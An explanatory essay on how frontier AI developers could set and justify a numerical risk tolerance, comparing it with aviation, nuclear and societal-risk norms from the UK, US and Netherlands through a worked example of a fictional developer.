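# How an AI developer can justify accepting more or less risk than other industries do

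## What is a risk tolerance, and why should a company explain its own?

A risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation commits not to exceed. In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, regulators set or supervise most such limits, and engineers design to them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, largely set their own. Since 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. These policies seldom include a maximum probability of harm that the company would accept. A developer may have good reasons to accept more or less risk than an aircraft manufacturer does, but nobody outside the company can weigh those reasons until the company gives them.

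### Risk, and what remains of it

The international standards that companies draw on define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, which covers organisations of every kind, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes both a missed product launch and a windfall. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the safety definition for AI, because the main aim there is to protect human life and physical integrity. The safety definition also suits the question of tolerance better, because it excludes a company's own business setbacks.

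A developer's limit on the probability of harm is unclear unless the developer also gives the period it covers. A 1% chance per year is a different limit from a 1% chance over the whole life of a model.

A risk tolerance is a limit on residual risk, which is what risk managers call the risk that remains after safeguards. They call the risk before safeguards "inherent". Safeguards can reduce the probability of a harm, its severity, or both. For example, a model that could explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen may carry a high inherent risk but a much smaller residual risk if filters reliably block the relevant answers.

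Safety regulators also distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying from an activity, from societal risk, which is the yearly chance that the activity kills many people in one event. Suppose that 10,000 people live near a chemical plant where small accidents kill one of them every ten years on average. Another 10,000 people live near a second plant, which has no small accidents but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 of them. At both plants, each resident's yearly chance of death is 1 in 100,000, and the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk would therefore treat the two plants alike, though only the second could kill 1,000 people in one event. Societal risk matters a good deal for AI because developers' safety frameworks deal mostly with large single events.

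### Appetite, capacity and capability thresholds

Risk tolerance is easy to confuse with two other terms companies use. Risk appetite is the amount of risk a company wants to take on in pursuit of its aims. Risk capacity is the amount it could survive, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as what an organisation can take on without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals. In an ordinary business gamble, where the losses fall on the owners, the firm wants some risk, permits itself a little more, and stops well short of ruin. This relationship breaks down when the losses fall on other people. An AI company might survive an event that killed thousands of strangers, but might go bankrupt over a failed product that hurt nobody. A company's risk capacity, and even more so its risk appetite, is therefore a poor guide to how much risk it may impose on the public.

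A more common substitute is a capability threshold, a level of AI performance that triggers particular safeguards. Most frontier developers use such thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how thresholds and tolerance should fit together. Campos and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. In their scheme, a developer first sets a tolerance. It then models, step by step, how a given capability could lead to harm, and works out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability to keep the residual risk within the tolerance. Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of security, because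 without it the yearly chance of very large economic damage would exceed 1%.

Without the 1%, that example still gives a usable rule, which is to apply a certain level of security at a certain score. Most published thresholds have this form. The rule doesn't include a probability of harm, and the risk behind it can change while the rule stays the same. If more criminal groups start using AI tools, or if defenders improve their systems, the same score with the same security will correspond to a different chance of damage. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds in general on these grounds because, in their view, these thresholds often leave out the threat landscape and other outside conditions.

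### Two ways to state a tolerance

Campos and colleagues describe risk as the product of probability and severity per unit of time, and they prefer a tolerance that puts numbers on both probability and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's later assessment of the industry, gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. This tolerance limits the chance of exceeding a certain level of damage, which is more informative than a limit on the product. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% annual chance of losing $50 billion both come to $5 million a year, so readers given only the product could not tell which the developer had in mind.

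Some harms are hard to quantify. For these, and for the near term in general, Campos and colleagues would let a developer describe a harmful scenario in words and attach a number only to its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They use the 10% figure only as an illustration and do not recommend it. It would be a loose limit. If the chance were 10% every year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 65%. The scenario is also broad, since "damage" could mean a brief local power cut or a long national one.

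The 10% in the example could be one developer's risk or the total from all AI systems. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance in one place as a level that developers commit not to exceed and in another as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. The two can be very different. If ten developers each ran a separate 10% risk, the chance of at least one attack in a single year would again be about 65%, even though each developer had kept to its own limit.

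### Who should set it, and what a developer owes in the meantime

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic failures of aircraft in the United States. SaferAI has also given a practical reason for regulators to set a limit on the probability of harm. Because AI changes quickly, such a limit should stay usable for longer than a list of capability thresholds and matching safeguards.

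When Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025, no regulator had set such a limit for AI, and no developer had stated one in the form they recommend. They therefore proposed that, in the interim, developers should state and document their own tolerance, consult the public, and seek guidance from regulators where it is available. A developer whose tolerance departs significantly from the norms of other industries must also justify the departure in writing, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis, which compares a decision's gains and losses in a common unit, usually money.

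Legislators and regulators have since set some requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Because each company writes the framework it is held to, it still largely chooses its own level of risk and still has reason to explain that choice.

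Campos and colleagues do not say how large a departure must be to count as significant, or which industry's norm a developer should use when the norms differ. Their proposal also uses cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues call poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty.

### Stricter and looser are not symmetrical

A "lower" risk tolerance is a stricter one, because the company accepts less risk. The word "lower" confuses people because a low limit sounds like a low standard. "Stricter" and "looser" avoid this confusion.

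Accepting more risk than the norm and accepting less both have downsides, but they affect different people. A looser tolerance places extra risk on outsiders, most of whom had no part in the decision and some of whom will never use the product. The developer owes them an explanation of what they gain in return and why it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. A stricter tolerance means more testing and later releases. The company bears much of that burden, but if a model would have sped up the search for a drug, the delay also harms patients.

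A company should explain a looser risk tolerance more fully than a stricter one, mainly because of what happens if it is wrong. A developer that is too cautious loses revenue, which gives it a strong commercial reason to reconsider. One that is too lax may profit from its mistake for years before any harm occurs, and other people may bear most of that harm. A stricter tolerance still deserves some explanation, because if a company announces a very demanding limit without giving its reasoning, outsiders have little basis for judging whether it intends to keep the limit once a competitor moves ahead.

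SaferAI's scoring reflects the same asymmetry. Stelling and colleagues turned the framework of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and used them to grade the published policies of twelve developers, each on a scale from 0% to 100%. Two of the criteria concern the process for arriving at a tolerance:

- Criterion 2.1.2.1 is that developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available". Assessors look for a structured process for public input, and for conditions under which the developer must obtain input from regulators.
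- Criterion 2.1.2.2 is that a developer justifies and documents "any significant deviations" from the risk tolerance norms of other industries. Assessors look for a justification, such as a cost-benefit analysis, if the developer's tolerance is higher than in industries such as nuclear power or aviation.

The title of the second criterion covers risk tolerances both stricter and looser than those of other industries, as the original proposal by Campos and colleagues did, but its checklist covers only looser ones. Read literally, the checklist does not require a developer with an unusually strict tolerance to justify it. That is defensible as a matter of priorities, though it drops part of the original proposal.

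Developers have scored almost nothing on either criterion, but under SaferAI's weights the two together make up only 1.75% of the overall grade. The scores also record whether a company has written a commitment down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed process could still earn credit. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, and several of the researchers also helped write the framework behind it. A low score is therefore best read as showing how far a company falls short of SaferAI's proposal, not that it broke an agreed rule.

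### Why silence is also a choice

A developer that publishes no risk tolerance still has one, because whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough to release a model, it accepts the remaining risk. Campos and colleagues call this an implicit tolerance and add that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

An earlier SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, illustrates the point with a conversation of a kind SaferAI says it encountered often. Two people are discussing ASL-3, a tier in Anthropic's safety framework that pairs a level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. One thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because a certain misuse of the model could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% with the safeguards in place. When asked whether 5% is acceptable, he says it is, because the figure could not go much lower and inaction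 would be at least as risky. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 50,000, and he has defended it with a one-sentence cost-benefit argument that nobody outside the conversation will hear. The two people also mix a disagreement about facts (how likely is the attack?) with one about values (how likely is too likely?), and tests of the model could help only with the facts.

Outsiders cannot distinguish a developer's risk estimate from its risk tolerance by studying its safeguards. Suppose two developers have identical models and protections. One believes the residual risk of a mass-casualty attack is 0.1% a year and would accept no more than that. The other believes it is 2% and accepts that. Their conduct looks the same from outside, so a critic cannot tell whether to dispute a developer's estimate or its standards unless the developer states its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues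 point out that a written limit also lets others see when the company weakens it.

Companies have understandable reasons not to disclose their risk tolerance. The SaferAI post suggests that some may already make such estimates internally but withhold them because the numbers would look unserious. Publishing a limit may also create legal exposure, particularly under a law like California's. A more principled objection is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to show that a developer has stayed within a numerical limit. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods fall short of this, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can create a false sense of precision.

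The objection is a reason to doubt confident claims of compliance, but a weaker reason not to state a tolerance at all. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a company can make that decision while admitting that its estimate of the actual risk is rough. SaferAI's post cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, and outside criticism then improved both the estimates and the reactors.

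## How much risk do other industries accept?

Papers on AI risk usually cite two norms from other industries. In US aviation, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and in UK nuclear power, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death is unacceptable. These figures measure different things, and neither limits the total harm its industry does. Norms for accidents that kill many people at once are closer to what most AI safety frameworks cover, but they get less attention.

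### Aviation's one in a billion

The aviation figure comes from guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued in 1988. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that any failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is one particular way for an aircraft's systems to fail, such as the loss of all flight controls, and the figure applies to each condition separately.

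Engineers usually explain the one-in-a-billion limit by accident history. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Engineers assume that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

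The one-in-a-billion norm covers one failure condition at a time and leaves out pilot error and many other causes of crashes, so it doesn't limit how often airliners crash. The *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026), which Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E compiled for their regulator, cites a US accident rate of 0.033 per million flight hours for 2019 to 2023, down from 0.126 for 2004 to 2008. The recent rate, about one accident per 30 million hours, is some 33 times the norm's figure but doesn't breach it.

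### One person's yearly risk

Britain has an unusually explicit scheme for individual risk. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), drew the scheme up for nuclear power stations and extended it to other hazards in 2001. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* sorts risks into three bands:

- Unacceptable risks rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. This band begins at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.
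- Tolerable risks are those that people will put up with for the sake of some benefit. They expect in return that those responsible will assess the risk properly, review it from time to time and keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- Broadly acceptable risks are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life. This band lies below 1 in a million a year, for workers and the public alike.

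Actual risks are usually far below the upper limits. HSE gives death rates for 1999/2000 of 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. Even the highest of these rates was about one-thirteenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. An employer whose staff faced a risk just under that limit would be an extreme outlier, so it would be odd to treat the limit as the risk that industry usually accepts.

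Two AI papers give the nuclear version of these limits in the wrong unit. Koessler and colleagues give them as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the wording. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates the UK's nuclear sites, gives both figures as an individual's risk of death from accidents per year in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft. The two AI papers cite an earlier edition, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), revised in 2020, which took its overall risk levels from the same HSE framework.

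The regulator's figure of "1 in 10,000 per plant-year" applies to each person, though a reader could easily take it to mean that a plant may kill somebody once in 10,000 years of operation. If 10,000 people each faced the maximum risk, one of them would die every year on average. Few people live near enough to a reactor for that to be realistic, but a developer that copied the figure with the wrong unit could set a tolerance thousands of times stricter or looser than it intended.

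ONR also explains how analysts should estimate the risk they compare with the limit. For someone outside the site, they choose a hypothetical person at a particular location and allow for wind, weather and protective measures such as evacuation. They should use best estimates rather than worst cases where they can, because the original bands came from real industrial data. A pessimistic estimate would make a plant look worse against the limits than the industries that supplied the data.

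The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on risks that people already face. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led it to promise an explicit safety policy, and it adopted the goals in 1986. According to Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E, the goals have two numerical objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

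Accidents of all kinds kill very roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the first objective comes to about 1 in 2 million. That is some 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public, but the ratio overstates the difference between the two approaches. The NRC's figure is a goal for the risk to an average person living near a plant, while the British one is the level at which a regulator starts to consider closing the plant. The NRC's goal is also relative to other accident risks, so if roads and homes became twice as safe, reactors would have to become safer too.

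Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million directly, so engineers work with events that come earlier in an accident. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* reports that US operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's threshold for core damage is ten times stricter. Because these figures are per reactor, a fleet of 100 reactors at the American threshold would suffer core damage about once a century, though a damaged core need not kill anyone if the containment around it holds.

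### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't single out large accidents, so some regulators add a criterion for societal risk, usually using an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are normally logarithmic, with each step a tenfold increase.

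Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a consultancy's guide, points out that individual and group risk come from the same set of accident scenarios. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the scenarios with their frequencies and death tolls. For each number of deaths N, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the scenarios that would kill at least N people. In an invented example, a plant's only possible accidents are a leak that would kill 10 people and happens 5 times in a million years, a fire that would kill 100 and happens 0.2 times, and an explosion that would kill 1,000 and happens 0.01 times. The regulator draws a straight line on the same chart and checks whether the plant's curve stays below it. The table compares the plant with two such lines, which set the same limit at 10 deaths but different limits at higher death tolls.

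| Deaths, at least | Invented plant (accidents per million years) | Line with slope −1 | Line with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.21 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The plant passes the first test everywhere. It fails the second at 100 deaths and fails by a factor of ten at 1,000.

The slope shows how much worse the regulator considers one large accident than many small ones with the same total death toll. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. This line is neutral about size, because it allows as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people as from accidents that kill 10 to 100. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, so the expected deaths allowed in each band are a tenth of those in the band before. People who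 favour the steeper line argue that a huge accident overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community. Opponents object that a regulator who follows it will spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one, even though both deaths matter equally.

The Netherlands' long-standing guide value for hazardous plants is the steeper, slope −2 line in the table. It limits accidents that kill 10 or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year, those that kill 100 or more to 1 in 10 million, and those that kill 1,000 or more to 1 in a billion. Dutch authorities have treated the line as guidance and could approve a plant above it if they gave public reasons. Campos and colleagues want something similar from AI developers.

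British criteria are single points rather than lines. The general one treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. For nuclear sites, ONR uses accidents that kill 100 or more, counting eventual deaths from radiation as well as immediate ones. It sets the upper level at 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower at 1 in 10 million. Extending the general criterion with a slope of −1 gives 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, which is ten times looser than the nuclear upper level and a thousand times looser than the Dutch guide value. Part of the gap with the Dutch value exists because the British points mark what is intolerable, while the Dutch line marks the level above which a risk has to be explained.

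A single point treats 100 deaths and 100,000 deaths alike, which is a weakness for anyone worried about very large disasters. The nuclear regulator, ONR, partly makes up for this with other principles. It wants operators to show that they have practically eliminated any accident sequence that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material, meaning that the sequence is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. HSE goes further in principle and holds that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

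### Why the norms differ

Accepted risk varies partly with who bears it and whether they chose it. British workers may face ten times as much risk as the public, but they are paid for it and can in theory leave. HSE's limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E found that regulators in the chemical industry often set stricter thresholds for involuntary risks. In spaceflight, they describe a general assumption of risk because the industry is built on exploration. Some regulators also protect people who cannot easily get away. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

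How much risk people tolerate also depends on the benefits, which HSE says include jobs, lower production costs, convenience and the upkeep of basic infrastructure. Those benefits don't always go to the people in danger, which is one reason the British scheme doesn't allow them to be traded off against risk in the top band. The scheme combines three ways of judging risk. In the top band, everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection. In the lower bands, the judgment depends mostly on how the cost of a safeguard compares with the harm it prevents. What the best available technology can do is a factor in every band.

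Available technology can make a risk standard stricter even if people's attitudes to danger stay the same. One of the NRC's goals is that nuclear power should pose no more risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity, so a safer alternative would raise the standard for reactors. But technology is a poor test by itself. HSE observes that a standard based only on what is technically possible would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

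Past accidents probably explain some of the difference in how much risk industries are allowed to take. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. In Britain, the government brought in licensing for adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. HSE acknowledges that the historic risk of death was low and that regulators normally reserve licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants, but consultation showed that the public wanted licensing anyway.

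Blame also affects how the public reacts. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, a risk within the broadly acceptable band. Gas incidents still caused concern, particularly when landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

For these reasons, it is hard to read a norm as society's settled judgement of how much protection a life deserves. The aviation figure came from a particular accident record and a round-number guess at how many ways an airliner can fail. If a regulator had picked 1,000 failure conditions instead of 100, the figure would be one in 10 billion.

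### Limits, targets and aspirations

Norms also differ in what happens when someone exceeds them. Exceeding a legal limit is unlawful. Engineers aim to meet a design target before a product enters service, and regulators use an aspiration to guide their own policy. Most of the figures that AI papers cite are design targets, aspirations, or rules of thumb for inspectors.

| Norm | Figure | What it applies to | Status |
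|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft design | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each catastrophic failure condition | Design target in FAA guidance |
| UK individual risk, upper level | 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | One person | Regulators' guideline |
| UK individual risk, lower level | 1 in a million a year | One person | Point below which regulators seldom press for more |
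| UK nuclear societal risk | 1 in 100,000 a year (upper), 1 in 10 million (lower) | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more | Inspectors' guideline |
| UK general societal risk | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at one site that kills 50 or more | Regulator's guideline |
| Dutch societal risk | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 100 times rarer for each tenfold rise | Accidents at one plant | Guide value |
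| US nuclear safety goals | 0.1% of comparable existing risks | People who live near a plant | Aspiration in a policy statement |

The UK's nuclear rules combine dose limits, probability figures and a general duty to reduce risk. Regulations set statutory limits on radiation doses, and an operator that exceeds one breaks the law. The probability figures have a weaker standing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes that its risk framework "has no legal status" and exists to show inspectors where to concentrate. The law also requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a duty that has no numerical threshold and applies even when the risk is already tiny. In separate guidance, ONR compares its accident targets to reference levels and traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements.

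An old plant may exceed even the "unacceptable" level and stay open if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant. ONR also accepts temporary periods of higher risk, such as during a difficult repair, but not solely because they are short. It warns inspectors to watch for operators who keep extending these periods, and operators may not average the risk over a longer time to make it look smaller.

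The lower level causes the opposite confusion. Older British guidance called it a "basic safety objective", which sounds like something to aim for. The 2026 draft renames it the "regulatory focus level" and says it should not be treated as a target, since it only marks where further scrutiny would waste the regulator's time. Companies have still used such figures as targets. EDF Energy, for example, adopted the regulator's numbers as its own design objectives and compared the calculated risks of a reactor design for Britain with them. HSE says its 2001 framework is a guide for inspectors and that it would not expect the average company to read it, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses it widely.

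A company can borrow an inspector's figure as long as it doesn't treat the figure as the whole standard. ONR considers good practice in engineering and management more important than the numbers, and has found that the calculated risks of plants that follow good practice are generally tolerable. A nuclear operator therefore relies on decades of accepted methods and uses the probability as a check.

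Outside nuclear power, the norm can be hard to find. Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E conclude that aviation has no single risk threshold that applies to every operator. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to aircraft design. Airlines must run a safety management system for their operations, a formal process for finding hazards, judging their likelihood and severity, and controlling them. Each airline or airport decides what level of risk is acceptable within that process, and the FAA monitors the result. The utilities have a stake in this conclusion because their own regulator is considering a risk tolerance for them, but they cite the federal rules directly on this point.

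Federal agencies similarly require American chemical companies to assess hazards and plan for accidents but don't set a general limit on the probability of death, while Britain and several EU countries do set numerical limits. US pipeline regulators set minimum safety standards and leave risk thresholds to the companies, many of which don't have any. In a 2016 study that the utilities cite, conducted for the federal pipeline regulator, nearly half of the operators surveyed had defined a level of risk they would not tolerate.

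## How can an AI developer's tolerance be compared with those norms?

An AI developer has to put its tolerance and other industries' norms into the same unit before comparing them. Aviation measures risk per flight hour, nuclear regulators measure it per reactor or per person living nearby, and most criteria for large accidents apply to a single site. An AI model has no flight hours and no site, and the people it might harm could live anywhere. The developer therefore has to make several choices to get a common unit, and those choices can make the same tolerance look a thousand times stricter than the norm or 100,000 times looser.

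### Finding a unit

Campos and colleagues convert the aviation norm of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 plane-years. That figure is a billion divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it assumes an aircraft that flies continuously. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours.

A developer could count hours of use instead. If 100 million people each used its models for ten hours a year, the total would be a billion hours, and the aviation figure would allow one catastrophe a year for each way the models could fail. That allowance would grow with use. An hourly rate suits aircraft because each extra flight adds its own chance of a crash and carries passengers who wanted the trip. It doesn't suit a biological attack, because the chance of an attack depends on a few malicious users rather than on total hours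 of use, and most of the victims may never have used the model.

The number of users matters more for ordinary accidents, such as bad medical advice. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration looks at how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients face that risk. A developer could estimate accidents from a chatbot the same way.

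For large single events, the most practical unit is the yearly chance of the event. Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months because it matches the business cycle, but they point out that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. A company that looked only 12 months past each release would miss an attack that took longer to prepare. It can avoid this problem by assessing the risk from every model it has ever released each year.

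The developer also has to say which events its limit covers. A limit that covers fewer kinds of event should be stricter, because each kind is only part of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is roughly their sum. If an AI developer accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance each of a biological disaster, a cyberattack and loss of control over a model, it would be accepting a total of about 3 in 10,000.

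The comparison also requires deciding where harm counts and how directly the AI must cause it. The US nuclear safety goals cover people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, but an AI developer that sells its services worldwide may have to count harm anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover harm that follows directly from developing or using a model, including harm by malicious users, and exclude indirect effects such as harm to workers who lose their jobs because of the model.

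### One tolerance and several norms

Northmoor, a fictional AI developer, accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models will cause an event that kills 1,000 people. The limit covers all of its models and every kind of event, and 100 million people are exposed to the risk. A toll of 1,000 is a reasonable threshold for a limit on disasters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the UK government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

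For simplicity, this comparison assumes that Northmoor's actual risk equals its limit, that the event kills exactly 1,000 people, and that all 100 million people are equally likely to be among them. The expected toll is then 0.1 deaths a year, which gives each person a 1 in a billion chance of dying each year. British regulators treat a risk to one person as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year, so Northmoor's limit is a thousand times stricter than that threshold requires.

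A far more dangerous company would pass the same test. If each of 100 million people may face a 1 in a million chance of death a year, the norm allows 100 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a disaster that kills 1,000 people about once a decade. Northmoor could also cut its calculated individual risk by a factor of 80, without making anything safer, by counting all 8 billion people in the world as exposed.

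The individual limit gives this odd result because it is meant to stop any one person from bearing too much risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar value system, proposed by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. In Starr's example, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Northmoor's risk is spread thinly over a very large population, so a test for concentrated risk barely detects it.

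The criteria for societal risk fit the case better because they cover events that kill many people. Britain's general criterion is 1 in 5,000 a year for an event that kills 50 or more people, and Northmoor's event would kill 20 times as many. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of −1), it is 1 in 100,000 a year for Northmoor's event, and Northmoor tolerates ten times that risk. The British criterion is a single point, so Northmoor would have to defend the assumption that the limit falls this way.

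The Dutch guide value limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people to 0.001/N². For accidents that kill 1,000 or more, the limit is 0.001/1,000², or 1 in a billion per year, so Northmoor's tolerance is 100,000 times too loose by this standard. Koessler and colleagues report an equivalent formula for Dutch nuclear plants.

Other societal norms are just as far apart. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, which found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The unacceptable level is 1 in 10,000, the same as Northmoor's figure, under a British criterion for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in a billion under the Swiss criterion for fixed installations and tunnels.

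| Norm | Yearly chance it would allow for Northmoor's event | Northmoor's tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| UK individual risk, broadly acceptable level | 1 in 10 | 1,000 times stricter |
| UK transport of dangerous substances, unacceptable level | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| UK general societal risk, extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times looser |
| UK nuclear societal risk, upper level for 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times looser |
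| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, unacceptable level | 1 in a billion | 100,000 times looser |
| Dutch societal risk | 1 in a billion | 100,000 times looser |

Northmoor could object that these societal norms apply to one site or transport route, whereas its models serve much of the world. If a country had 1,000 hazardous plants, each exactly at the extended British limit, together they would have an accident with 1,000 deaths about once a century. If Northmoor is more like that whole industry than a single plant, it is 100 times stricter than the British limit. The objection has some force, but it depends on Northmoor bringing benefits on the scale of 1,000 plants, which it would have to show. It also fails against the Dutch line, because 1,000 plants on that line would have such an accident once in a million years, and Northmoor would still be 100 times looser.

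Whether Northmoor deviates from the norm therefore depends on which norm it picks. This is a problem for Campos and colleagues' proposal that developers justify significant deviations from other industries, because Northmoor could cite the individual limit, find that it is stricter than the limit requires, and conclude that it has nothing to justify. It would be more honest for Northmoor to publish its results under several norms, including those it fails, and explain which one it considers the closest match. For a company whose main danger is a single large disaster, the closest match should be a societal norm.

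### Levels proposed for AI itself

A risk limit set specifically for AI would avoid most of these conversions, but US law doesn't supply one. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no law or current proposal requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks of frontier AI. Researchers have written much more about how a developer should set and use a limit than about what the limit should be.

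Koessler and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, recommend that companies first set a limit on risk and then use it to help choose capability thresholds. In Northmoor's case, suppose that its models could cause the event only through biological attacks, and that two groups a year seriously try to carry one out with the models' help. If a model gives each group an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the yearly risk without safeguards is about 2 in 1,000, and safeguards must remove 95% of it to reach Northmoor's tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If a more capable model gives each group an extra 1 in 100 chance, safeguards must remove 99.5%. Northmoor could set its first capability threshold at an extra chance of 1 in 20,000 per group, because below that the risk is within its tolerance even without safeguards.

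Everything in this calculation except the tolerance is an estimate. If 20 groups made the attempt instead of two, the less capable model would also need safeguards that removed 99.5% of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded its limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of automatically cancelling a release. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that none of them estimates the overall risk.

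*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes several levels of risk instead of one. These tiers run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and each has a set of safeguards attached in advance. A developer would place a model in a tier at several points, from before training until after release, and would not deploy it if safeguards couldn't bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

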